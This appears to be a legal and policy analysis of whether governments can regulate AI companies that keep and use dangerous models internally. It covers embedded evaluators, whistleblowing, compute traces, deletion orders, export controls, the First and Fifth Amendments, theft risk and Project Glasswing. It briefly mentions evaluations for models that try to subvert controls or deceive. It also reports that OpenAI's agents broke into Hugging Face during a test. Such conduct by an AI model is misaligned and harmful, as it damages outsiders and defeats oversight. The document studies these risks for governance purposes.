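Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, but said it kept the right to approve reports by firms it had not worked with before. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

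Money can also weaken an evaluator's independence. Anthropic pays Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess.

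OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. It can publicly explain the limits of its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- **METR** is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.
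- **Transluce** has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire** is analysing what happens inside the models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

The assessors can see OpenAI's unreleased models, source code and training data where their task requires it, far more than outsiders usually get. But they have less access than employees. An outside safety researcher points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee contacts Apollo's team without OpenAI's advance approval, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more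 staff, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and Transluce may not publish results about models that are only internal. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, and objects that OpenAI can often approve the individual members of each team. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of its criticism.

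Checking a limit on retention depends most on who chooses the models that evaluators see. METR, which had broad access at Anthropic, came across an unreleased model from 2022. OpenAI selects the models that Apollo and Transluce see, so they may never learn of one it left out. Anthropic compares its arrangement with the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank cannot send its examiners away.

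### Employees who report problems

Staff may know about an unregistered model that no auditor has seen. Under SB 53, a large developer must give certain employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company, and must give anyone who makes a report monthly updates on its investigation. The law also protects reports to the Attorney General and federal authorities.

These protections cover only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, so they probably exclude an engineer who maintains the storage servers, even though that engineer is more likely to come across a hidden copy. The law also doesn't list private evaluators such as METR among the recipients of protected reports, so an employee who tells them about a hidden model may have less protection than one who tells the Attorney General.

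In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI was right that the three broke its rules, the dismissals may make other employees afraid to speak too.

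Whistleblower protection also works only if somebody recognises the problem. Kwon and Casper note that an insider has to understand why something matters to a regulator and then risk their career to report it. Hundreds of employees could notice if the company in version C ignored a suspension order, whereas in version A perhaps three people know where the files are.

### Government testing before release

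The US government tests some models itself, but only when their developers volunteer them. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House had finished a framework for the tests by early August.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still confidential in early September. Neither the government nor the companies had to publish test results or say who had taken part. Altman said OpenAI had submitted its model Astra and found the process productive, but outsiders could not tell what standard Astra had met.

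The 30-day period is counted back from a release date, so it can't be set if a company plans no release. Early in 2026, four developers went further and gave METR, a private organisation, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. A government programme could ask for the same access, but developers could refuse under a voluntary scheme.

### Training, running and storing leave different traces

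Suppose the invented company's model has a trillion weights, stored at one byte each. The model would take up one terabyte and fit on a single drive, but training and running it would require far more equipment.

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can carry out about 10^15 operations a second. Assume that a large job gets 40% of that, or 4×10^14. The company trained its model with 3×10^26 operations:

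3×10^26 ÷ 4×10^14 = 7.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 8.7 million chip-days

The company would need about 87,000 chips to finish in 100 days. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 120 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes.

Running the model takes less computing power than training it. If 500 employees each use 100 million tokens a day, that takes 10^23 operations a day, which requires about 2,900 chips. For one person, the main limit is memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the weights takes at least 13 chips, or in practice two servers with eight chips each.

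| Activity | H100 chips | Power | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in 100 days | About 87,000 | About 120 megawatts | A large data centre, its electricity use and chip purchases |
| Use by 500 employees | About 2,900 | About 4 megawatts | Little, if the chips sit in a larger data centre |
| Use by one person | 16 | About 22 kilowatts | Almost nothing |
| Storage | None | None while the drive is unplugged | Nothing |

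Newer chips would lower these numbers, but training would still need thousands of times more hardware than one person's use.

Inspectors who find the data centre still can't tell what the company does there. The same building may train one large model, train several small ones or serve millions of customers. To tell these apart, inspectors would need the company's records of which jobs ran on which chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training. An inspector could then check whether training the model as the company described would produce that snapshot. No government has used such a system.

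Use is harder to identify than training. At a company that serves the public, 2,900 chips could be a small part of the fleet, so a regulator would probably need the company's logs to tell internal work from customers' requests.

Moving a copy can also leave traces. Sending one terabyte over a connection of one gigabit a second takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes, long enough for a company that watches its outgoing traffic to notice. But copying a terabyte between machines inside a data centre is routine.

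### What past deletion orders required

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has already made companies destroy AI models. Its cases concerned the misuse of personal data, not dangerous capabilities:

- **Everalbum (2021)** ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and kept photos after people closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos, the face data of users who had not consented, and any models or algorithms it had developed even partly with users' biometric data.
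- **WW and Kurbo (2022)** offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight and, according to the FTC, collected their data without proper parental consent. The companies paid $1.5 million and had to destroy the improperly collected data and any models that they had built with it.
- **Rite Aid (2023)**, a pharmacy chain, used face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. It had to delete the images and any models derived from them, and tell outside firms that had received the images to do the same. The order also barred it from using the technology for surveillance for five years.

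All three cases ended in settlements, so the companies had agreed to the deletion. They mainly used written statements under penalty of perjury to show that they had complied. The FTC could also demand further reports and interview staff.

A sworn statement is useful because the person who signs it risks prosecution if it is false, and a colleague who knows of another copy can contradict it. But it cannot prove that no copy exists. An inspector could go further by having the company fill a drive with random data, then reading the drive back to confirm that it no longer held the weights. This would not detect a backup with a cloud provider or on a disk in somebody's desk.

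The incentives would also be different for a frontier model. A company might have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the training run, and it could keep the resulting model by hiding a single drive.

### Backups, variants and imitations

Even an honest company might miss some copies. Developers save the weights at intervals during training so they can recover from a crash, and a version saved a day before training ends may be almost as capable as the final one. Automatic backups add more copies. A careful order would require a full inventory first and cover intermediate versions as well as the finished model.

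Altered copies of a model are harder to find than exact ones. Investigators often search for a known file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If an engineer changes one weight out of a trillion, the hash changes completely. Compressing the weights to half a byte each also changes the hash, and shrinks the file to 500 gigabytes. An inspector could instead compare the weights themselves, because those of a lightly retrained model usually stay close to the original values. The inspector would need to keep a sample of the original weights, so an order to destroy every trace of a model would also remove the best way to find its copies.

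Distillation, or training a smaller model on the original's answers, produces a model that is even harder to trace. The smaller model is usually weaker overall, but it may keep a particular dangerous ability if the answers covered it. Investigators could look for records of the training data or for similarities between the two models' answers. Neither method is conclusive, because records can disappear and models trained on the same public text may also give similar answers.

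The FTC's wording would be too broad if a legislature copied it. Its orders covered models that a company had developed "in whole or in part" with the tainted data. Applied to a dangerous model, that wording could cover every later model whose training code the dangerous model had helped write. At Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, that might be every new model. A narrower order could cover copies, retrained versions and models trained on the original's answers, though inspectors would still have trouble identifying the last group.

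### Which rules a government could enforce now

Rules on large training runs are the most practical. A government could make companies register runs above 10^26 operations and check their statements against chip purchases, electricity use and data centre records. It could also set security conditions for a declared model and send inspectors to check access lists and logs, much as it inspects laboratories and nuclear sites. An emergency order like those in the FRONTIER Act would be fairly easy to police in version C, because 500 employees would have to stop using the model. These measures need new legal powers and trained staff, but no new technology.

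Enforcement would depend on insiders in cases that only a few people know about. These include use by a small team, private use by the company's leaders, a model missing from the register and, in version B, a "test" that is really ordinary research. Logs help, but the company keeps them and may be able to alter them. For such cases, a legislature would probably achieve more by protecting all staff, including those who speak to approved evaluators, than by raising the fines.

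No existing tool can guarantee complete deletion or reliably detect distilled models. Confirming what a data centre computes without exposing the company's secrets would require technology that is not yet in use. A deletion order could still reduce the danger by leaving fewer copies and fewer people with access to them. Anyone who kept a hidden copy would also need thousands of chips to use it for research on the scale of version C.

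The protection would be much weaker against biological misuse. At the efficiency assumed above, 16 chips could produce 10 million tokens of help with a biological weapon in under an hour. Even at a fiftieth of that speed, they would need less than two days.

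## Could the US government lawfully restrict possession?

The US government could probably restrict possession lawfully if Congress passed a law allowing it. A court would probably uphold a duty to report a dangerous model or secure its weights, and might well uphold a temporary order to stop using it. A permanent ban with forced deletion would be the hardest to defend, partly because the government might have to pay for the deleted model. Without a new law, the closest existing power is export control, which the government used against Anthropic in June 2026. Export control applies to transfers, including some that happen inside a company's own offices.

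### How export control reaches a company's own staff

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the United States. Its rules also cover "deemed exports". If a company in California releases controlled technology to an Indian engineer working there, the law treats this as an export to India, and the company may need a licence. Releases to US citizens and lawful permanent residents aren't deemed exports.

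Much depends on what counts as a "release". According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS has usually used the word to mean handing over the technology itself, such as a program's source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that a brief look or potential access does not necessarily count. Someone who sends a model a question and reads the answer never sees its weights, but an employee who works directly with the weights probably does receive the technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, also thinks export control fits the weights best, but warns that requiring licenses for them could shut out foreign researchers whom a company needs to fix its model.

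In version C of the test case, the rule would most clearly cover the few foreign engineers who maintain or retrain the weights. Its coverage of other foreign staff, who only type questions, is doubtful. In version A, a foreign administrator who could open the stored files but never does has only potential access. In all three versions, the company could keep the model indefinitely if only Americans and permanent residents handled it. Export control can therefore limit who inside a company works with a model, but it can't make the company give up the model.

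### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule seems not to have covered deemed exports (releases to foreign nationals within the United States), because its licence requirement was in a part of the regulations that exempts them. If so, an American laboratory could have let its foreign staff work with the weights without a licence.

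The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* recounts. BIS stopped enforcing it but did not formally rescind it until November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Category 4E091 was therefore still in the regulations when Commerce acted against Anthropic in June 2026, but the department relied on other powers. The replacement rule restricts the use of advanced chips through foreign data centres by companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and certain other countries. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

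### The Fable 5 directive

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence for any export of its Mythos or Fable models. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reproduces a sentence from the letter that expressly included deemed exports and covered any "foreign person", wherever they were. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that this included its own foreign employees. Mondaq (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for all customers.

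Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company privately that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

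Both grounds had weaknesses. The second concerns particular countries, but the order applied to foreigners from all countries. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. In a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires. One of them, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act five weeks later.

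The Commerce Department could respond that access to a model is nearly as good as having it, because a rival can train its own model on the first model's answers. The Harvard Law Review calls this argument unconvincing because the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

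On 26 June Lutnick lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports, but he kept those on Fable 5. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, he withdrew the controls on both models. DW reports that Anthropic had first agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had sued on 23 June to overturn the directive, but the withdrawal a week later made most of the relief it sought unnecessary.

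The main doubts about the government's case concern customers who use a model remotely. These doubts matter least for a model kept inside a company, because it has no customers. The claim that foreign staff need a licence to handle weights is stronger, although Commerce would still have to show that one of its legal grounds applied.

### Did the directive make cooperation compulsory?

President Trump's executive order on voluntary testing, issued ten days before the letter, had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the directive made the testing programme voluntary in name only, because companies now knew what could follow a refusal. Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and released the model more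 widely only after the administration approved.

The government justified the directive as urgent. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Mythos, and that Anthropic had refused a request to pause the release. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, compared the bypass to making a cyberweapon operable and described the directive as a reluctant last resort. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find.

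The public evidence doesn't show who was right about the danger. But the criticism holds even if the government was right, because a request is hardly voluntary when refusing it leads to an order. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic also supports a fair and transparent law that would let the government block unsafe releases.

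This matters especially for unreleased models, because officials learn about them mainly from their developers. A developer that expects that sharing a worrying test result will lead to a sudden order has a reason to share less.

### Why a possession rule would need Congress

Courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that, under this "major questions doctrine", AI licensing would need new legislation. A general ban on possessing models would need it at least as much, since no existing law clearly gives an agency the power to impose one.

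Congress must rely on a power the Constitution gives it, most likely its power over interstate commerce. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because having a gun there was not economic activity. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), it let the government ban marijuana that patients grew at home for themselves, because all such use together could affect the national market. A commercial developer's possession of a frontier model is closer to *Raich*, since the company spends hundreds of millions of dollars on the model and competes through its research even if it never sells the model.

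### Are model weights speech?

The First Amendment restricts laws that limit speech. Mark and Scher argue that it probably protects the algorithms for training and running a model but not the weights. Engineers write the algorithms as readable text, discuss them and teach them in university courses, but nobody discusses a trillion weights individually. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code because both instruct a machine and do not express ideas to people.

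They rely partly on *Bernstein*, a 1999 case about a professor who wanted to publish encryption software. They write that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to protect object code, but the court left that question open for lack of evidence and later withdrew its opinion. The comparison could also work against the government, because a company could argue that showing weights to foreign staff, like showing them object code, is not a deemed export. Export law and free speech law can classify weights differently, but the government would have to explain why.

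A newer decision supports Mark and Scher's conclusion better. In February 2026 another appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled on files for 3D-printing guns. The court wrote that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use or intent (opinion reprinted in the appendix to Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026). It said courts must look at who is communicating with whom through the code, and why. In version A, the company is not using its stored weights to communicate with anyone.

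Opponents can rely on *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. On this view, a court considers what the code does only when deciding whether the regulation is justified. Defense Distributed, which publishes the gun files, asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to adopt this approach. In *Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit treated even object code as speech when programmers share it with one another. AI researchers share weights and study them to learn how models work, so the same argument could protect weights even though few people can read them.

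A company could also argue that a model is a tool for producing speech. Mark and Scher accept that the First Amendment probably protects text that people write with models. A law can violate the First Amendment by burdening the means of publishing. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used.

Mark and Scher are probably right about weights that a company only stores or runs, and the government could win even if they are wrong. The court in *Corley* upheld a law against software that unlocked DVDs because the law targeted what the software did. The government would have a similar defence for a rule covering models that can substantially help someone build a weapon. A rule based on the opinions in a model's answers would face a much stricter test.

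A security condition would be the easiest rule to defend on speech grounds, because the company could still use the model and would not have to say anything. A reporting duty would be slightly riskier. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A duty to report test results and storage arrangements confidentially would be safer than a duty to publish opinions about risk. A temporary order would be easier to defend than a permanent ban because the company could regain use of the model.

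### Private possession

The Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that a state may not punish someone merely for possessing obscene material in private at home. Police had found obscene films while searching Robert Stanley's home for evidence of illegal gambling. The Court reasoned that people have a right to receive information and ideas, and that the government may not try to control their private thoughts.

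In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on possessing child pornography, even at home. Ohio was trying to protect the children in the pictures, not to improve viewers' thoughts. The Court accepted that punishing possession could shrink the market for the material and encourage people to destroy it.

A ban on a dangerous model would resemble the law in *Osborne* more than the one in *Stanley*, because its purpose would be to protect other people. But making child pornography harms a child, whereas training a model need not harm anyone. The argument that banning possession shrinks the market is also weak when applied to a company that never sells its model. The government would have to rely instead on the risks of theft, misuse and loss of control.

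The invented company would gain little from *Stanley*, which protects possession at home, not in a data centre. In 1973 the Court refused to extend *Stanley* to a cinema, and in *Stanley* it said that governments could still ban possession of drugs, guns and stolen goods. A company probably could not use the right to private possession to defeat even a permanent ban. Someone who keeps an open-weight model on a computer at home would have a stronger claim. The government could most easily defend a reporting duty for that person, because checking a security condition could require inspecting the home and a ban would take the files away.

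### Would forced deletion require compensation?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Weights are probably property. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, and a developer that keeps its weights secret has a good claim that they are a trade secret.

Requiring a developer to hand the weights to the government would look most like a taking. In *Horne* (2015), the Court required compensation when officials demanded part of farmers' raisin crop. An order to destroy something dangerous is different because the government gains nothing it can use. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Court held that Virginia did not have to pay owners for cedar trees it had ordered them to cut down because the trees carried a disease harmful to nearby apple orchards.

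Whether the government would owe a company compensation could depend on when the law passed. In 2018 the federal government ordered owners of bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire faster, to destroy them or hand them in. An appeals court refused compensation in 2021 because federal law had already restricted machine guns when the owners bought the devices. (The Supreme Court struck down the 2018 rule in 2024 for other reasons.) A company that trained its model before any restriction existed could argue that it had no such warning, but a company that trained its model after Congress passed the law would have known it might have to delete the model.

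Even a company that won its claim would normally receive money rather than the right to keep the model. The payment could be large, since a court would usually consider what the weights were worth as well as what the company had spent on training.

On property grounds, a security condition is the easiest rule to defend because the company keeps both the model and its secrets. A reporting duty is nearly as easy to defend if officials keep trade secrets confidential. *Monsanto* suggests that the government may owe compensation if it promises to keep information secret and then publishes it.

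A temporary order is less likely to be a taking than a permanent one. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require compensation. But land keeps its value much longer than an AI model does. The FRONTIER Act's 135-day suspension could last for most of the time that a model is ahead of its rivals, and renewals could cover the rest.

The company would also be entitled to a fair procedure. Mark and Scher advise legislators to define exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. An order to delete the weights permanently would need the most careful hearing, because the company could not recover them if it later won its appeal.

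### Secrets that private companies create

American law can treat information as secret even if the government did not produce it. The Atomic Energy Act defines "Restricted Data" as information about designing nuclear weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate energy. Such information is secret from the moment it exists, whoever creates it. In 2001 the Department of Energy used this power to classify parts of a laser method for enriching uranium that a private Australian company had developed.

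The main court test of the Act ended without a final ruling. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together largely from public sources. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

A comparable law for AI would be most open to constitutional challenge if it stopped researchers from publishing. Mark and Scher call this a classic prior restraint, which courts allow only to prevent direct, immediate and irreparable harm. A rule that made a company guard weights it had no wish to publish would avoid most of this problem. The existing Act would not cover the hypothetical company's model, because its danger is biological, not nuclear. The Act might apply to a model from which users could extract nuclear weapon designs, but no court has decided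 whether model weights can be Restricted Data.

The law on defence information comes closer to a ban on possession. Section 793(e) of Title 18 makes it a crime for someone with unauthorised possession of national defence information to wilfully keep it and fail to hand it to an official entitled to receive it. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the person passed it on, but for some kinds of information they must prove that the person had reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign country. Harold Martin, a former National Security Agency contractor, was sentenced to nine years in prison in 2019 for keeping such material, much of it at home.

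Section 793(e) would be a poor fit for weights that a company trained itself. Courts have generally limited "national defence information" to material that the government keeps closely guarded, and a company does not ordinarily need permission to possess its own work. Prosecutors would have a better case if the government had lent the company classified data for training and the company kept the resulting weights after its authorisation ended.

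The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is a milder precedent. It lets the government order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret if publication would harm national security. Outside wartime and national emergencies, each order lasts at most a year unless the government renews it. The inventor can claim compensation. A temporary order on an unreleased model could work similarly.

Of the four kinds of rule, a security condition has the closest support in these secrecy laws, because they mainly exist to control who can see the information. A confidential reporting duty would also fit, since officials can't protect a secret they don't know about. A permanent ban would have the least support, because Congress would have to make it a crime for a company to keep something it had lawfully made.

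## Should retention be regulated when nothing is distributed?

The case for regulation is strongest where staff run a dangerous model with access to tools, because that is how unreleased models have already harmed outsiders. A model in storage mainly poses a risk of theft, which good security can reduce. Most of the objections apply to an outright ban on possession, and much less to duties to report and guard a model. The best evidence for letting a company keep such a model comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview. The defenders found a great many software flaws, but repairs have been slow.

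### Risks that outsiders cannot see or refuse

Customers who distrust a chatbot can stop using it, but Hugging Face could not opt out of the test in which OpenAI's agents broke in, because it was not a participant and did not know about the test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that this is like a new aircraft falling out of the sky on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers. The company gains from research whose risks fall partly on strangers. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, concludes that safeguards must also cover risky uses "behind closed doors".

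The best reply is that the law already deals with risks to strangers. People can sue a company that carelessly harms them, and *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that this ordinary duty of care exists without any new AI statute. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* adds that new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones, and that measures less sweeping than either side imagines are often enough. It finds little evidence that the agents at Hugging Face acted of their own volition, though its two writers claim no special expertise in AI.

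That reply works for harm on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in, where a court can order payment for damaged servers and lost time. It works badly for mass harm, because no AI company could compensate the victims of a pandemic, who might never learn which model had helped cause it. Whether the agents had a will of their own also matters less than it seems, since software can do terrible damage without one, as Breakthrough Journal's writers accept.

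### A reason to keep the strongest model private

When duties begin at release, a company can avoid them by not releasing. Brinton argues in *If it's not safe for the public* that the delay between internal use and release hides progress from the public and needlessly intensifies the race between companies. He estimates Anthropic's internal lead at about 5 points, or 5.4 when he accounts for the period when the company had withdrawn Fable 5. The government ordered that withdrawal, so an order against release can widen the gap between a company's own staff and everyone else.

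But a company that withholds a model gives up the sales. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, and a transparency report costs very little by comparison. Companies also have other reasons to withhold models. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards.

Today's light reporting duties probably don't have much influence on whether a company that depends on sales releases a model. The argument is stronger for a laboratory that sells little, and it would grow stronger if a legislature made release much harder, for instance by requiring months of government tests, but left internal use alone.

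### Theft that nobody can undo

A company cannot recall stolen weights the way it can correct a bad product. In *Locked Down*, an essay on state control of AI, Leicht expects officials to ask developers whether somebody will eventually steal their models. Developers can only answer with probabilities, and he doubts that this will satisfy an intelligence agency.

The risk of theft adds up across companies and years. In a hypothetical example, suppose five companies each hold a model with the same dangerous capability, and each faces an independent 5% chance of theft every year. The chance that all five get through two years without a theft is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one theft is about 40%.

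| Invented case | Calculation | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| Five holders, two years | 1 − 0.95^10 | 40% |
| Four holders, two years | 1 − 0.95^8 | 34% |
| Two holders, two years | 1 − 0.95^4 | 19% |
| One holder, two years | 1 − 0.95^2 | 10% |
| Five holders, six months | 1 − 0.95^2.5 | 12% |
| Five holders, two years, with a yearly risk of 1% | 1 − 0.99^10 | 10% |

Reducing the number of holders and shortening retention both lower the total risk a great deal, but if only one of five companies deletes its model, the total falls only from 40% to 34%. Cutting each company's yearly risk from 5% to 1% lowers the total as much as removing four of the five holders. A security rule could therefore achieve much of what a ban would, if companies can improve their security that much.

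The assumption that thefts are independent is doubtful. Companies use some of the same software and suppliers, so a single flaw could expose several of them together. In the extreme case, where any theft takes all five models, the two-year chance of a theft falls to 10%. The yearly risk should be lower for encrypted files on a disconnected drive than for a model that 500 employees use.

Supporters of retention can reply that a stolen model soon loses its special value because similar models become available elsewhere. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. This reply is reasonable for cyberattacks if defenders use the time to repair their software, but it is weak for biological weapons, because vaccines and better disease surveillance take longer to build and a second model with the same ability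 adds to the danger.

### Private power without public scrutiny

Stix and colleagues argue that a company with a much stronger model than anyone else could gain power that voters and governments cannot see. California's history with SB 53 supports their point about secrecy. Transformer reports that an earlier version of the bill would have made companies' reports on the risks of internal use public, but companies fought this fiercely and legislators dropped it. Now a single AI science adviser in the state's emergency office reviews the reports, and Thomas Woodside, co-founder of Secure AI Project, says, "There's no way to know from the outside."

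Voluntary scrutiny may fill part of the gap. Apollo Research will publish two reports on its work inside OpenAI. According to thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These terms suit technical questions about a model's behaviour well, but they are less useful for finding out whether the company's leaders are misusing the model, because the leaders could refuse to confirm what an employee said.

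### Stored weights that harm no one

One argument against regulating retention is that a model on a disconnected drive harms no one, so the law should punish harmful uses and careless storage but not possession. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that strict limits on possessing powerful models "would pose serious risks to personal liberty". They are concerned with a future in which dangerous capabilities have spread far beyond the leading companies, and a government might have to police what thousands of people keep on their own machines. This concern carries less weight when only a handful of corporations hold the models.

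The reply is that a rule about use may come too late. An idle model can be stolen, and a company can start using a stored model without anyone outside noticing. People who want the law to target "use and security" have also already accepted a duty on whoever holds idle weights, because a security requirement applies even if nobody runs the model. In version A of the test case, the invented company only stores its model, and hardly anyone argues that it should be free to leave the files unprotected. The remaining dispute is over whether it should have to report them and whether a government should ever be able to order their destruction.

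### Defenders and researchers who need dangerous models

Project Glasswing is the main example of the good that can come from keeping a dangerous model. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026), Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. It also promised up to $100 million in free use. One early discovery was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.

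In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, many of them in fields such as power, water and healthcare. The published results come both from partners checking their own software and from Anthropic scanning open-source software.

| Who searched | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | About the first month | More than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity |
| Partners | April to July | At least 129,000 verified flaws of any severity |
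| Anthropic | Up to 22 May | 530 serious flaws reported to the software's maintainers, 75 of them repaired |
| Anthropic | April to October | About 5,500 verified flaws |

The spring figures come from Anthropic's initial *Project Glasswing* update (22 May 2026), and the later figures come from CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic expects the true effect to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered the survey used for the partner totals. Both that estimate and the survey answers are hard to check.

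Accounts from partners suggest that the discoveries were real. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* describes a recorded Microsoft meeting from mid-May. In April, Mythos had found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, a Microsoft program that businesses and governments use to manage documents. A manager said the model lived up to the hype and that staff were in "a mad dash" to repair flaws before 31 May, when they expected the rest of the world to catch up. Microsoft released more than 600 repairs on a single day in July, though ProPublica could not establish how many came from Mythos.

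Repair is the weak point of Anthropic's open-source work. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critique from a security company, counts only 217 repairs among the 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record of that work. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 repairs. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, assessed 25 of the 34 reports they had received. They rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities and rated the other six low in severity.

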